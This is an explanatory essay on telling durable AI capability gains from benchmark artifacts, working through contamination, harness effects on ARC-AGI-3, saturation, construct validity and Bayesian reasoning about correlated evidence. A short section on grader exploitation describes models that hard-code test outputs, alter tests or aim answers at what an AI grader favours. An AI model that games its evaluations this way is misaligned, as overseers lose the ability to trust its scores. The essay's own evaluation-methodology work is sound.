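# Using independent kinds of evidence to tell real AI capability gains from benchmark artifacts

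## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. The tasks can be exam questions, bugs to fix in real software, or small video games, and the score is usually a single number, such as the percentage of tasks a model completes. When companies release a model, they publish its scores next to its predecessor's, and sometimes a score is much higher. What should a reader believe about what the new model can do when that happens?

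Readers mostly care about capability, meaning what a model can do across tasks of a kind, including tasks outside any given test. Nobody observes capability directly. A score records how one model, running in one software setup, did on one list of questions under one grader, and everything beyond that is inference. Some jumps in score are durable gains, meaning improvements that still show on new tests and in real tasks months after the announcement. Others are benchmark artifacts, meaning rises in score that come from the test, the training for it or the way somebody ran it, with no matching rise in capability. A single jump can also be partly a durable gain and partly an artifact. An artifact doesn't imply that anyone cheated, since several of the causes are hard to avoid even for careful people.

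### How a score rises without the capability

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Language models train on much of the public internet, so a benchmark posted there may end up in the training data of the next model, which can then reproduce an answer without working it out. Older material carries more of this risk, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, found that about four in ten of those benchmarks reused questions from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Benchmark makers can reduce the risk by keeping questions private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of a contest in solving abstract visual puzzles, gives its top scores only for puzzles outside the public set, and describes the fully private ones as "theoretically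 free from leakage". The qualifier "theoretically" is fair, because anyone who tests a company's model over the internet has to send the questions to that company's servers.

A developer can also train for one test without ever seeing its questions, by studying the format, generating thousands of similar problems and training on those. The model gets better at that format, but perhaps at little else. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the visual puzzles. That was the best result for a commercial model that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the contest, had verified. A year later, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The two sets of puzzles differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, nobody would expect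 such a small model to draft a contract or repair a program the way Opus 4.5 can, so the similar scores support very different conclusions about capability.

Selective reporting can also raise a score. Suppose that ten runs of one model scatter around their average with a standard deviation of two points. If the scatter is roughly normal, the best run will lie about three points above the average, and a company that reports only that run gains three points without improving the model. The same thing happens when a company trains many variants and reports whichever did best, or runs many benchmarks and puts the flattering results in the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the charts OpenAI published with its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026 are "as always somewhat selected".

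Benchmarks contain mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions, and graders that reject correct answers because of their layout. Most of these lower scores, but they can also produce artificial gains. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require a specific output format, and a model that learns to follow the format will gain points on an arithmetic test without getting better at arithmetic. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, so a score of 99% is a reason to suspect that the model has memorised the key.

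A model may also exploit the grader. In a programming task scored by automatic tests, it can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or it can alter the tests. When another AI model does the grading, the model being tested can learn which style of answer the grader favours. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest of OpenAI's November models, as very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", and notes that most of the user feedback he gathered was negative. His description is one commentator's reading of other people's posts, but it would explain why the model has excellent scores and unhappy users.

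The remaining cause is the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and compute budget that testers use to run a model. Changing the harness can affect the score more than changing the model.

### One model at 70% and at 100%

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. The score compares how many actions the player needs with how many people needed when they first played the game, and 100% means that the player completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. Faisal reports that the same model scored 70.3% under the foundation's standard harness.

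The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post on the September predecessor of the November model, describes both. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With what ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories so that earlier work stays usable. Four recent models have scores under both setups.

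| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The results page doesn't name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was probably the adapter, since the model's standard score is much lower. The four models are within three points of each other with the adapter, where OpenAI leads, but more than thirty points separate them on the standard harness, where Anthropic leads. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra is 7.6 points or 0.1, depending on the harness. The 99.9% is also the best of six results, because ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, with the best coming from the third-highest level, and from 17.5%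 to 62.7% on the standard harness.

A harness can hide a model's ability as well as add to it. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the result puzzled the company's researchers, because the same model had settled a longstanding conjecture in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The Decoder reported that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. When OpenAI's own setup kept that reasoning, the score tripled. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. That policy is reasonable, but 7.8% is still a poor estimate of what the model could do. The problem came to light because the score did not fit the model's achievements outside the test.

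OpenAI's September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9%, up 92 points from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in under two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that GPT-6 Astra gets only 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. That is correct, but the headline overstates the case, because the model's share of the gain is large whichever change is counted first. If the model is changed first, it accounts for 55 points and the harness for 37. If the harness is changed first, and OpenAI's tripling would hold on the non-public games, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 23% with its reasoning retained, which leaves about 16 points for the harness and 77 for the model. Neither order is the right one, and the two contributions don't separate cleanly because the newer model gained more from the harness than the older one did.

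Another harness makes the gain nearly disappear. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games. With this harness and unchanged weights, it scored 95.4%, which leaves a successor less than five points to gain. Some of that score may be an artifact, because anyone can study the public games while designing a harness, and because the researchers used a higher effort setting to rerun each game that had scored below 80, then kept the better result. The harness also supplies a good part of the method, so it is unclear whether the ability belongs to the model or to the people who designed the harness.

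The adapter score better predicts how a model will do in a product that keeps its reasoning between steps, while the standard score is better for comparing companies on a common interface. It is a mistake to treat the difference between an old score from one setup and a new score from another as progress. Even a perfect score under either setup would be little evidence of ability beyond games of this kind. ARC Prize acknowledges that the environments are deterministic, have closed-ended goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

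### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. On the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, ten entries from three companies in ARC Prize's results table have the same score of 98.5%. Claude Fable 5 got that score in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 got it again in November, but on ARC-AGI-2 the later model leads by 93.8% to 89.2%. Two entries from 2 September, GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also tie at 98.5% on the first version. On the third, GPT-6 scores 99.95% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 35%, although some of that gap may come from the harness.

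A test that is too hard hides real gains, just as a saturated one does. Zeng and colleagues note that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch was 0.51%. With every model that close to zero, the benchmark could not have registered most improvements. Eight months later it had a perfect score, so the period in which such a test is informative can be quite short.

Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half had become saturated, the older ones more often. Keeping the test questions private did not protect against saturation. If leaked answers were the main reason scores reach the ceiling, privacy should have slowed saturation, so the finding is some evidence against contamination as the general explanation. Training aimed at a test's format could still explain saturation, because it doesn't require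 a leak.

Some measures have no maximum score. The best known is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, records how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length, and reports the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR can still run out of tasks long enough to measure the best models, and a favourable harness or an exploitable grader distorts a time horizon just as it distorts a percentage score.

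### How well benchmarks support the claims people make with them

The causes above all concern a rise in score. An older problem is whether the test measured the right thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. Bean and colleagues separate a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. A flaw in any of these undermines the conclusion. Their example is an exam that forbids calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

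Twenty-nine experts coded the 445 papers, which came from leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark had construct validity, and even an argument that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a third of the papers (35.2%) compared their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which is the basic check for what psychologists call convergent validity. These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample that two of them coded. The benchmarks in company announcements today may also be better or worse than the average in these conference papers.

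Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, a score *p* on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 50% on 100 questions, that is five points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 60%. Two models that differ by five points on such a test may well be equally capable. The comparison is more precise when both models answer the same questions, because the choice of questions then affects both scores. The formula also assumes random sampling, but 27.0% of the reviewed benchmarks took at least some of their data from whatever was readily available. This adds a sampling error that more questions will not remove.

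### What can stand beside a score

Rerunning the same benchmark will not expose most of these faults, because the same questions, grader and harness come back each time. Other kinds of evidence have their own ways of measuring and their own likely errors:

- scores on unrelated benchmarks, which should also rise if the new ability is a broad one;
- results on fresh questions of the same kind, which people wrote after the model's training ended;
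- trials on real work, in which somebody needs the result and can tell whether it is any good;
- usage and economic data, which show what people adopt, pay for and go on using;
- the judgement of experts, whether of a model's output or of where the field is heading.

How much another piece of evidence adds to a benchmark score depends on whether it could be wrong for the same reason as the score. Ten benchmark results that one company produced with the same generous harness may be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

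## Why agreement between independent sources counts as evidence

If two measurements have nothing in common except what they measure, and they give the same answer, then either the answer is right or two unrelated mistakes happened to match. Agreement counts as evidence because such a coincidence is unlikely. William Whewell made a version of this argument in *Novum organon renovatum* (1858). He held that a hypothesis gains most support when it explains facts of a different kind from those it was built to explain, and he called this the consilience of inductions. In one of his examples, Thomas Young calculated the length of a light wave from the fringes at the edges of shadows, and his figure came very close to an earlier one based on the colours of thin plates. If light did not come in waves, there would be no reason for the two figures to match. Coko, who writes on nineteenth-century ideas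 about evidence, calls this a no-coincidence argument.

Whewell also described how a false theory needs new suppositions as new facts are found. His example was the theory that light consists of particles, which gave the particles "fits" to account for the colours of thin plates and then "sides" to account for polarisation. A person who attributes every rise in a model's scores to artifacts can have the same problem, needing leaked questions to explain one benchmark, a lenient grader for the next and a generous harness for a third. The sceptic's case is much stronger if one supposition explains every rise, such as that the developer trained for the whole set of tests. Adding more tests from the same set does not weaken that explanation.

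Whewell was too confident in thinking that consilience made a hypothesis certain, though he knew of no case in which it had favoured one that later turned out false. The wave theory he admired included an ether for the waves to travel through, and physicists later abandoned the ether. Young's matching figures were good evidence about wavelengths but hardly any evidence about the ether. Similarly, agreement between several written exams supports a claim about written exams, but is only weak evidence that a model can run a project for a week.

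*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) gave the argument a more general form. Wimsatt calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving, detecting or measuring it. If each of *m* routes fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, then all of them fail with probability *p*ᵐ. Three such routes that each fail one time in five will all fail together less than one time in a hundred.

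Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources are independent, and Wimsatt's main example is a case where able researchers misjudged this. Group selection is the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps whole groups do better than other groups. By the late 1970s biologists had published a dozen mathematical models of it, and nearly all of them implied that it would rarely matter. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to the idea and some were hostile, which made the agreement look impressive. Then the biologist M. J. Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. He went back to the twelve models and identified five unrealistic assumptions, each unfavourable to group selection. Every model relied on at least three of them, and five models relied on all five. The modellers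 had simplified the problem in the same convenient ways without copying one another or conspiring, and Wimsatt calls the result illusory robustness.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists had the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observe that every test score mixes the trait under study with effects of the method. A score on an honesty questionnaire, for example, reflects both a person's honesty and their habit of ticking "agree". Two questionnaires may therefore give similar results because both are affected by that habit.

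They ask for both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that measures of the same ability agree even when they use different methods. Discriminant validity means that measures of different abilities don't agree too much. Checking both requires at least two abilities and two methods, with every ability measured by every method. The table of all the resulting correlations is called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The invented example below covers AI models' abilities in mathematics and translation, each tested with multiple-choice questions and with free answers that another AI model grades. A correlation of 1 means that models' scores on two tests rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that the scores are unrelated.

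| | Mathematics, multiple choice | Translation, multiple choice | Mathematics, free answer | Translation, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Translation, multiple choice | 0.40 | (0.88) | | |
| Mathematics, free answer | **0.65** | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Translation, free answer | 0.25 | **0.60** | 0.45 | (0.87) |

The figures in brackets show how well each test agrees with a repeat of itself. The bold figures, 0.65 and 0.60, compare the same ability across methods, and they are high enough to count as convergence. They exceed 0.20 and 0.25, the correlations between tests that share neither ability nor method. They also meet the harder requirement of exceeding 0.40 and 0.45, the correlations between different abilities tested in the same way. Sharing a method still raises the correlation between mathematics and translation by about 0.2, and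 neither ability accounts for that increase. Campbell and Fiske's last requirement is that the abilities relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, but checking this takes at least three abilities.

Now suppose that the bold figures were 0.15 and the same-method figures 0.75. Someone looking only at the free-answer tests would see strong agreement and conclude that the models had a broad ability, when the tests mostly measured how well each model pleased the grader. Campbell and Fiske found that real data often looked like this. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of each other for courtesy and for honesty correlated at 0.74, while the courtesy ratings and a word-association test of courtesy correlated at 0.13. A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with a test of a different trait. Three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with one another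 at only 0.23 to 0.31, and each correlated at least as strongly with a test of ordinary mental alertness in the same format. AI benchmarks have some of the same weakness. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did.

Campbell and Fiske write that independence is "a matter of degree," and they place all checks on one scale. The scale runs from repeating the same test, which shows whether the result is stable, to measuring the same ability by methods as different as possible, which bears on whether the result is true. Most comparisons of AI models fall between these ends, and it would help to know how much a given amount of dependence weakens the evidence.

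### A worked example

Bayes' rule answers the question for a simple case. In its odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if the gain is real than if it is an artifact. Suppose a new model's score jumps on a benchmark, and a reader wants to know whether the gain is real, meaning that it would also show on other tasks. Before seeing the score, the reader considers a real gain and an artifact equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The score jumps with probability 0.8 if the gain is real and 0.2 if it is an artifact. The likelihood ratio of one jump is therefore 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three independent jumps with this ratio raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%.

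"Independent" has an exact meaning here. Once it is settled whether the gain is general, news of one jump must not change the probability of the next. A common cause of error breaks this condition. Suppose that, when the gain is not general, there is a 0.15 chance that the developer trained for all the tests, and that each test then jumps with probability 0.8, just as it would with a general gain. Without a general gain, the probability of *n* jumps in *n* tests is now 0.15 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.85 × 0.2ⁿ. Dividing 0.8ⁿ by this gives the likelihood ratio:

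likelihood ratio = 1 / (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.25ⁿ)

| Jumps in a row | Probability of a general gain, independent tests | Probability of a general gain, possible training for all tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 73% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 86.9% |

The possibility of training for the tests lowers the probability of a real gain by seven percentage points after one jump and twelve after three. As *n* grows, 0.25ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the likelihood ratio approaches a maximum of 1/0.15, or about 6.7. More benchmarks therefore cannot raise the probability above 87%.

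Additional benchmarks soon add little evidence. Each jump in scores makes separate flukes less plausible, and after three jumps about 92% of the remaining doubt is about whether the developer trained for the tests. A fourth benchmark cannot reduce that doubt, because its score would jump just as readily if the developer had trained for it. It raises the probability that the gain is real from 86.0% to 86.7%.

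A source the developer can't influence adds much stronger evidence. Suppose a company tries the model on its own unpublished work, and the model does markedly better there with probability 0.8 if the gain is general and 0.2 if it is not, whether or not the developer trained for the benchmarks. A good result multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the probability that the gain is general from 86% to 96%. This source helps more only because its errors would have a different cause, since it is no more accurate than a benchmark. It would lose that advantage if the company's staff based their opinion on the published scores.

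The 0.15 is an assumption, and the ceiling depends heavily on it. The ceiling is 95% if the chance of training for all the tests is 0.05, and 77% if the chance is 0.30. A reader who has seen many scores from one developer therefore learns more by finding out how it trains its models than by collecting more of its scores.

### How many sources there really are

The worked example treats each result as a yes or a no. When sources give numbers, the same idea leads to a formula. Call the difference between what a source shows and the truth its error. Let *n* sources have errors of equal variance σ², and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two. The average of the sources then has an error with variance

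(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* fully independent sources would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of sources:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

When *r* = 0, ten sources count as ten, and when *r* = 1, they count as one. When *r* = 0.5, ten sources count as 1.8 and a hundred count as 1.98, with a limit of 1/*r*, or 2. Going from ten sources to a hundred therefore adds less than 0.2. Adding a single source of the same accuracy, whose error is unrelated to the others, adds a full 1 if the reader gives it its proper weight.

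Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes that many flawed benchmarks of mathematics should together improve the estimate of a model's mathematical ability "simply by the law of large numbers". This works only for error that differs from one benchmark to the next, because averaging any number of benchmarks does not reduce the error they share.

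It is easy to mistakenly use the correlation of scores for *r* in the formula, because published scores for many models are readily available. But scores also correlate when two tests accurately measure the same ability. In the first version of the worked example, the tests are independent by construction. Yet across many new models, half of them with a general gain, jumps on two of those tests would correlate at 0.36. Using 0.36 in the formula would count three independent tests as only 1.7. More accurate tests have more strongly correlated scores, so this mistake would discount their evidence more.

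The correlation between scores can also understate the error that two tests share. Two tests of unrelated abilities may have a low correlation of scores even though one faulty grader inflates both. The formula should use the correlation that remains when true ability is held fixed. In the second version of the worked example, this is the correlation of 0.22 among models without a general gain.

Nobody can observe true ability, so *r* can't be calculated from a table of scores. The multitrait-multimethod matrix helps partly, because agreement between different abilities tested in the same way suggests that the shared method is influencing the scores. But the abilities themselves may be correlated, as they tend to be in AI models, which makes that inference uncertain. Kearns warns that a model's size raises many scores at once. A better way to estimate *r* is to look at cases where the truth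 later became known and check whether the sources had erred in the same direction. Often a reader can only list what the sources share (a developer, a harness, a grader, a set of public questions) and make a rough guess.

### Can varied evidence confirm less?

According to the variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy, evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly the more diverse it is, other things being equal. In *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed that this is not always true. Two positive reports from one instrument can confirm a hypothesis more strongly than one positive report from each of two independent instruments.

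In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable and always gives the right answer, or useless and gives positive reports at random at some fixed rate, and nobody knows which. Suppose that an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable and that a useless one gives a positive report 20% of the time. By their equations, two positive reports have a likelihood ratio of 5.06 if they come from separate instruments and 7.25 if they come from the same one. Reports from the same instrument are stronger evidence here because the second one also tests the instrument. A useless instrument would probably have given at least one negative report, so if the hypothesis began at even odds, two positives raise the chance that the instrument is reliable from 20% to 76%. With two instruments, the chance for each rises only to 46%. In general, two positive reports from one instrument are stronger evidence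 than two from separate instruments when the chance that an instrument is useless, multiplied by the chance that a useless one gives a negative report, is more than one half.

The result is correct for instruments of that kind, but few faulty benchmarks behave like them. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a useless instrument makes a fresh random choice each time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, assumes instead that an unreliable source has a systematic bias, so one that leans towards positive reports gives them every time. With the same 20% figures, a second report from the same source then adds no evidence, and the likelihood ratio stays at 2.25. Reports from two independent sources still raise it to 5.06. Contamination is a systematic bias of this kind, because the leaked answers are still in the AI model when somebody repeats the test. Luck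 in a single run is closer to the randomness in Bovens and Hartmann's model, and repeating the test is a good way to rule it out.

Claveau's repair only partly saves the thesis. When he allowed for sources that are partly independent, he found exceptions, though only where the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, then found exceptions even among sources that are probably reliable. They distinguish variety in why sources might fail from variety in which consequences of the hypothesis the sources test. When they compare complete independence with complete dependence, variety in why sources might fail always helps, but variety in the consequences tested can do harm.

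A numerical example using their formulas shows how. A source is 70% likely to be reliable. If it is unreliable, it is equally likely to always give positive reports or always give negative ones. Each consequence holds with probability 0.5 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. One positive report has a likelihood ratio of 2.27. If the same source then gives a positive report about a different consequence, the ratio for the two reports together is 2.07, so the second report makes the hypothesis slightly less probable. This happens because both consequences would hold only a quarter of the time even if the hypothesis were true, while a positively biased source would always report both, so two positive reports are evidence of bias.

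Changing one number in the worked example produces the same effect. If a developer who trains for the tests succeeds on each with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8, the probability of a general gain peaks at 79% after three jumps. After ten jumps without a miss, it has fallen to 54%, because a real gain would have produced only about eight jumps in ten tests. When a company announces improvement on every benchmark it mentions, readers have some reason to wonder how it chose the benchmarks or prepared for them.

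A later article, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), objects that in both earlier models an unreliable source carries no information. In its own model, reliable instruments sometimes err at random, and biased ones lean in one direction without always giving the same answer. That is closer to AI testing, where a sound benchmark can miss a real gain and a model trained for a test can still do badly on it. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". It is still a good rule for judging AI models if variety means variety in the possible causes of error. Testing ten subjects with the same grader adds little of that variety, because the grader's errors can affect the scores in all ten.

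### When disagreement is informative

A general gain should raise scores on every test, but many real gains are narrow. A developer may improve a model's programming without changing its translation. Counting how many tests improved would treat the flat translation score as evidence against the gain, although a gain limited to programming should leave that score unchanged.

Suppose a model's score has jumped on a programming benchmark, and a reader initially considers three explanations equally likely. The table gives the probability of a marked rise on each test under each explanation.

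| Explanation | Programming benchmark | New programming questions | Translation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General gain | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gain in programming only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Leaked benchmark questions | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The jump on the benchmark doesn't help distinguish the three explanations, because it is equally probable under each. If scores also rise on the new programming questions but not on translation, a gain in programming only becomes 67% probable, and the other explanations fall to 17% each. Leaked questions become 76% probable if scores rise on neither of the other tests, and a general gain becomes 76% probable if they rise on both. The translation test applies discriminant validity to a change in scores, and is useful here because a real gain limited to programming should leave translation scores flat.

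The prediction has to come before the results, because afterward any mixture of rises and flat scores can look like a narrow gain in exactly the tests that rose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, Whewell gave a theory more credit for predicting unknown facts than for explaining known ones, and the risk of such after-the-fact explanations is a practical reason to agree with him.

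A flat score is also evidence against a real gain only if such a gain would probably have moved it. In the worked example, a disappointing result from the outside company would have cut the probability of a general gain from 86% to 60%, because a general gain had a 0.8 chance of showing up there. But on a saturated benchmark, a jump might have a probability of 0.02 with a general gain and 0.01 without one. Seeing no jump then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.99, which barely changes the probability of a general gain.

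Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two methods that should agree do not: neither method measures the ability, one of them measures something else, or the ability is not a single thing. Wimsatt likewise treats explaining each failure of agreement as part of the method. The mismatch between GPT-5.6 Sol's success in mathematics and its low score on ARC-AGI-3 was one such failure. Averaging the two results would have suggested a mediocre model. OpenAI instead looked for a cause, which led it to the harness.

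## Do scores on unrelated benchmarks rise together?

When Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, its announcement included a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model had the best score to date. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, notes that such tables are now common but statistically odd if each benchmark covers a different subject. How strongly nineteen improvements support a real capability gain depends on how closely benchmark scores usually move together, and why. Putting the scores on one scale is a useful start.

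### One scale for many tests

It is hard to compare a percentage on one benchmark with a percentage on another, because 60% on a difficult test can take more ability than 90% on an easy one. Exam boards have the same problem when students sit different papers. One solution is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar idea to whole benchmarks. Their formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

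expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. If a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a model that can do one can do nearly all. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

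Epoch AI uses this formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty on the index, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the first version of ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in capability would therefore add 20 points on one test and 47 on the other, so the size of a reported jump depends a good deal on which benchmark a company emphasizes.

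The method can compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link them. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 0.1:

| | Test P | Test Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

Since σ(1) is 0.73, model B's capability must be 10 units above the difficulty of test P. Since σ(−1) is 0.27, its capability must also be 10 units below the difficulty of test Q. Test Q is therefore 20 units harder than test P. Model A's capability equals the difficulty of test P, and model C's equals the difficulty of test Q, so C is 20 units more capable than A.

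That conclusion depends entirely on model B. Suppose B had seen some of test P's questions during training and scored 88% instead of 73%. Since σ(2) is 0.88, B would appear to be 20 units above test P, and test Q would appear to be 30 units harder than test P. Model C's lead over model A would grow from 20 units to 30, although neither had seen a leaked question.

Real data contain many more links. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. No set of values fits so many scores exactly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between predicted and observed scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10%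 and 90%, because the curve is nearly flat outside that range and differences in capability barely change the score. With this many links, one contaminated score has little effect. But an error that raises many scores also raises the index, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that the index will overestimate some models if their developers optimise for certain benchmarks.

The scores determine only relative positions. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. If model A in the example were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and model C were GPT-5, model B would be at 140. A value of 160 means only that a model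 is above GPT-5 by half the distance between the two anchors. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Giving each model a single number is a strong simplification, because it implies that the more capable of two models should do better on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they used a single number for simplicity. The formula still works better than one might expect. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average, although it was fitted to those same scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

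### How much the scores have in common

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks directly, using rank correlations, which show how similarly two tests order the models that took both. The median correlation across all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only about 0.11 lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories.

Epoch AI warns that wide date ranges inflate correlations between benchmarks. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank Opus 4.5 higher. Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Two benchmarks can more easily rank models differently over such a narrow range.

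When most correlations in a table are high, statisticians look for a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests. A formula shows how the two are related. If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the largest component accounts for this share of the total variation:

share = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

A general factor would account for 8% of the variance in scores on twelve unrelated tests, and 75% if every pair of tests correlated at 0.73. A large general factor is therefore mostly another way of reporting high correlations, and it doesn't explain them.

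Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 open models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, after allowing for a smaller factor of knowledge and reading. In people, the average correlation between cognitive tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

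They had expected to find four separate abilities beneath the general one, but that model didn't give an interpretable solution. Some of the individual correlations suggest why. They had classed HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a scene, as reasoning and Winogrande, in which it works out what a sentence refers to, as reading, yet the two correlated at 0.95. HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 with a set of quantitative problems they had also classed as reasoning. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the labels lack both convergent and discriminant validity.

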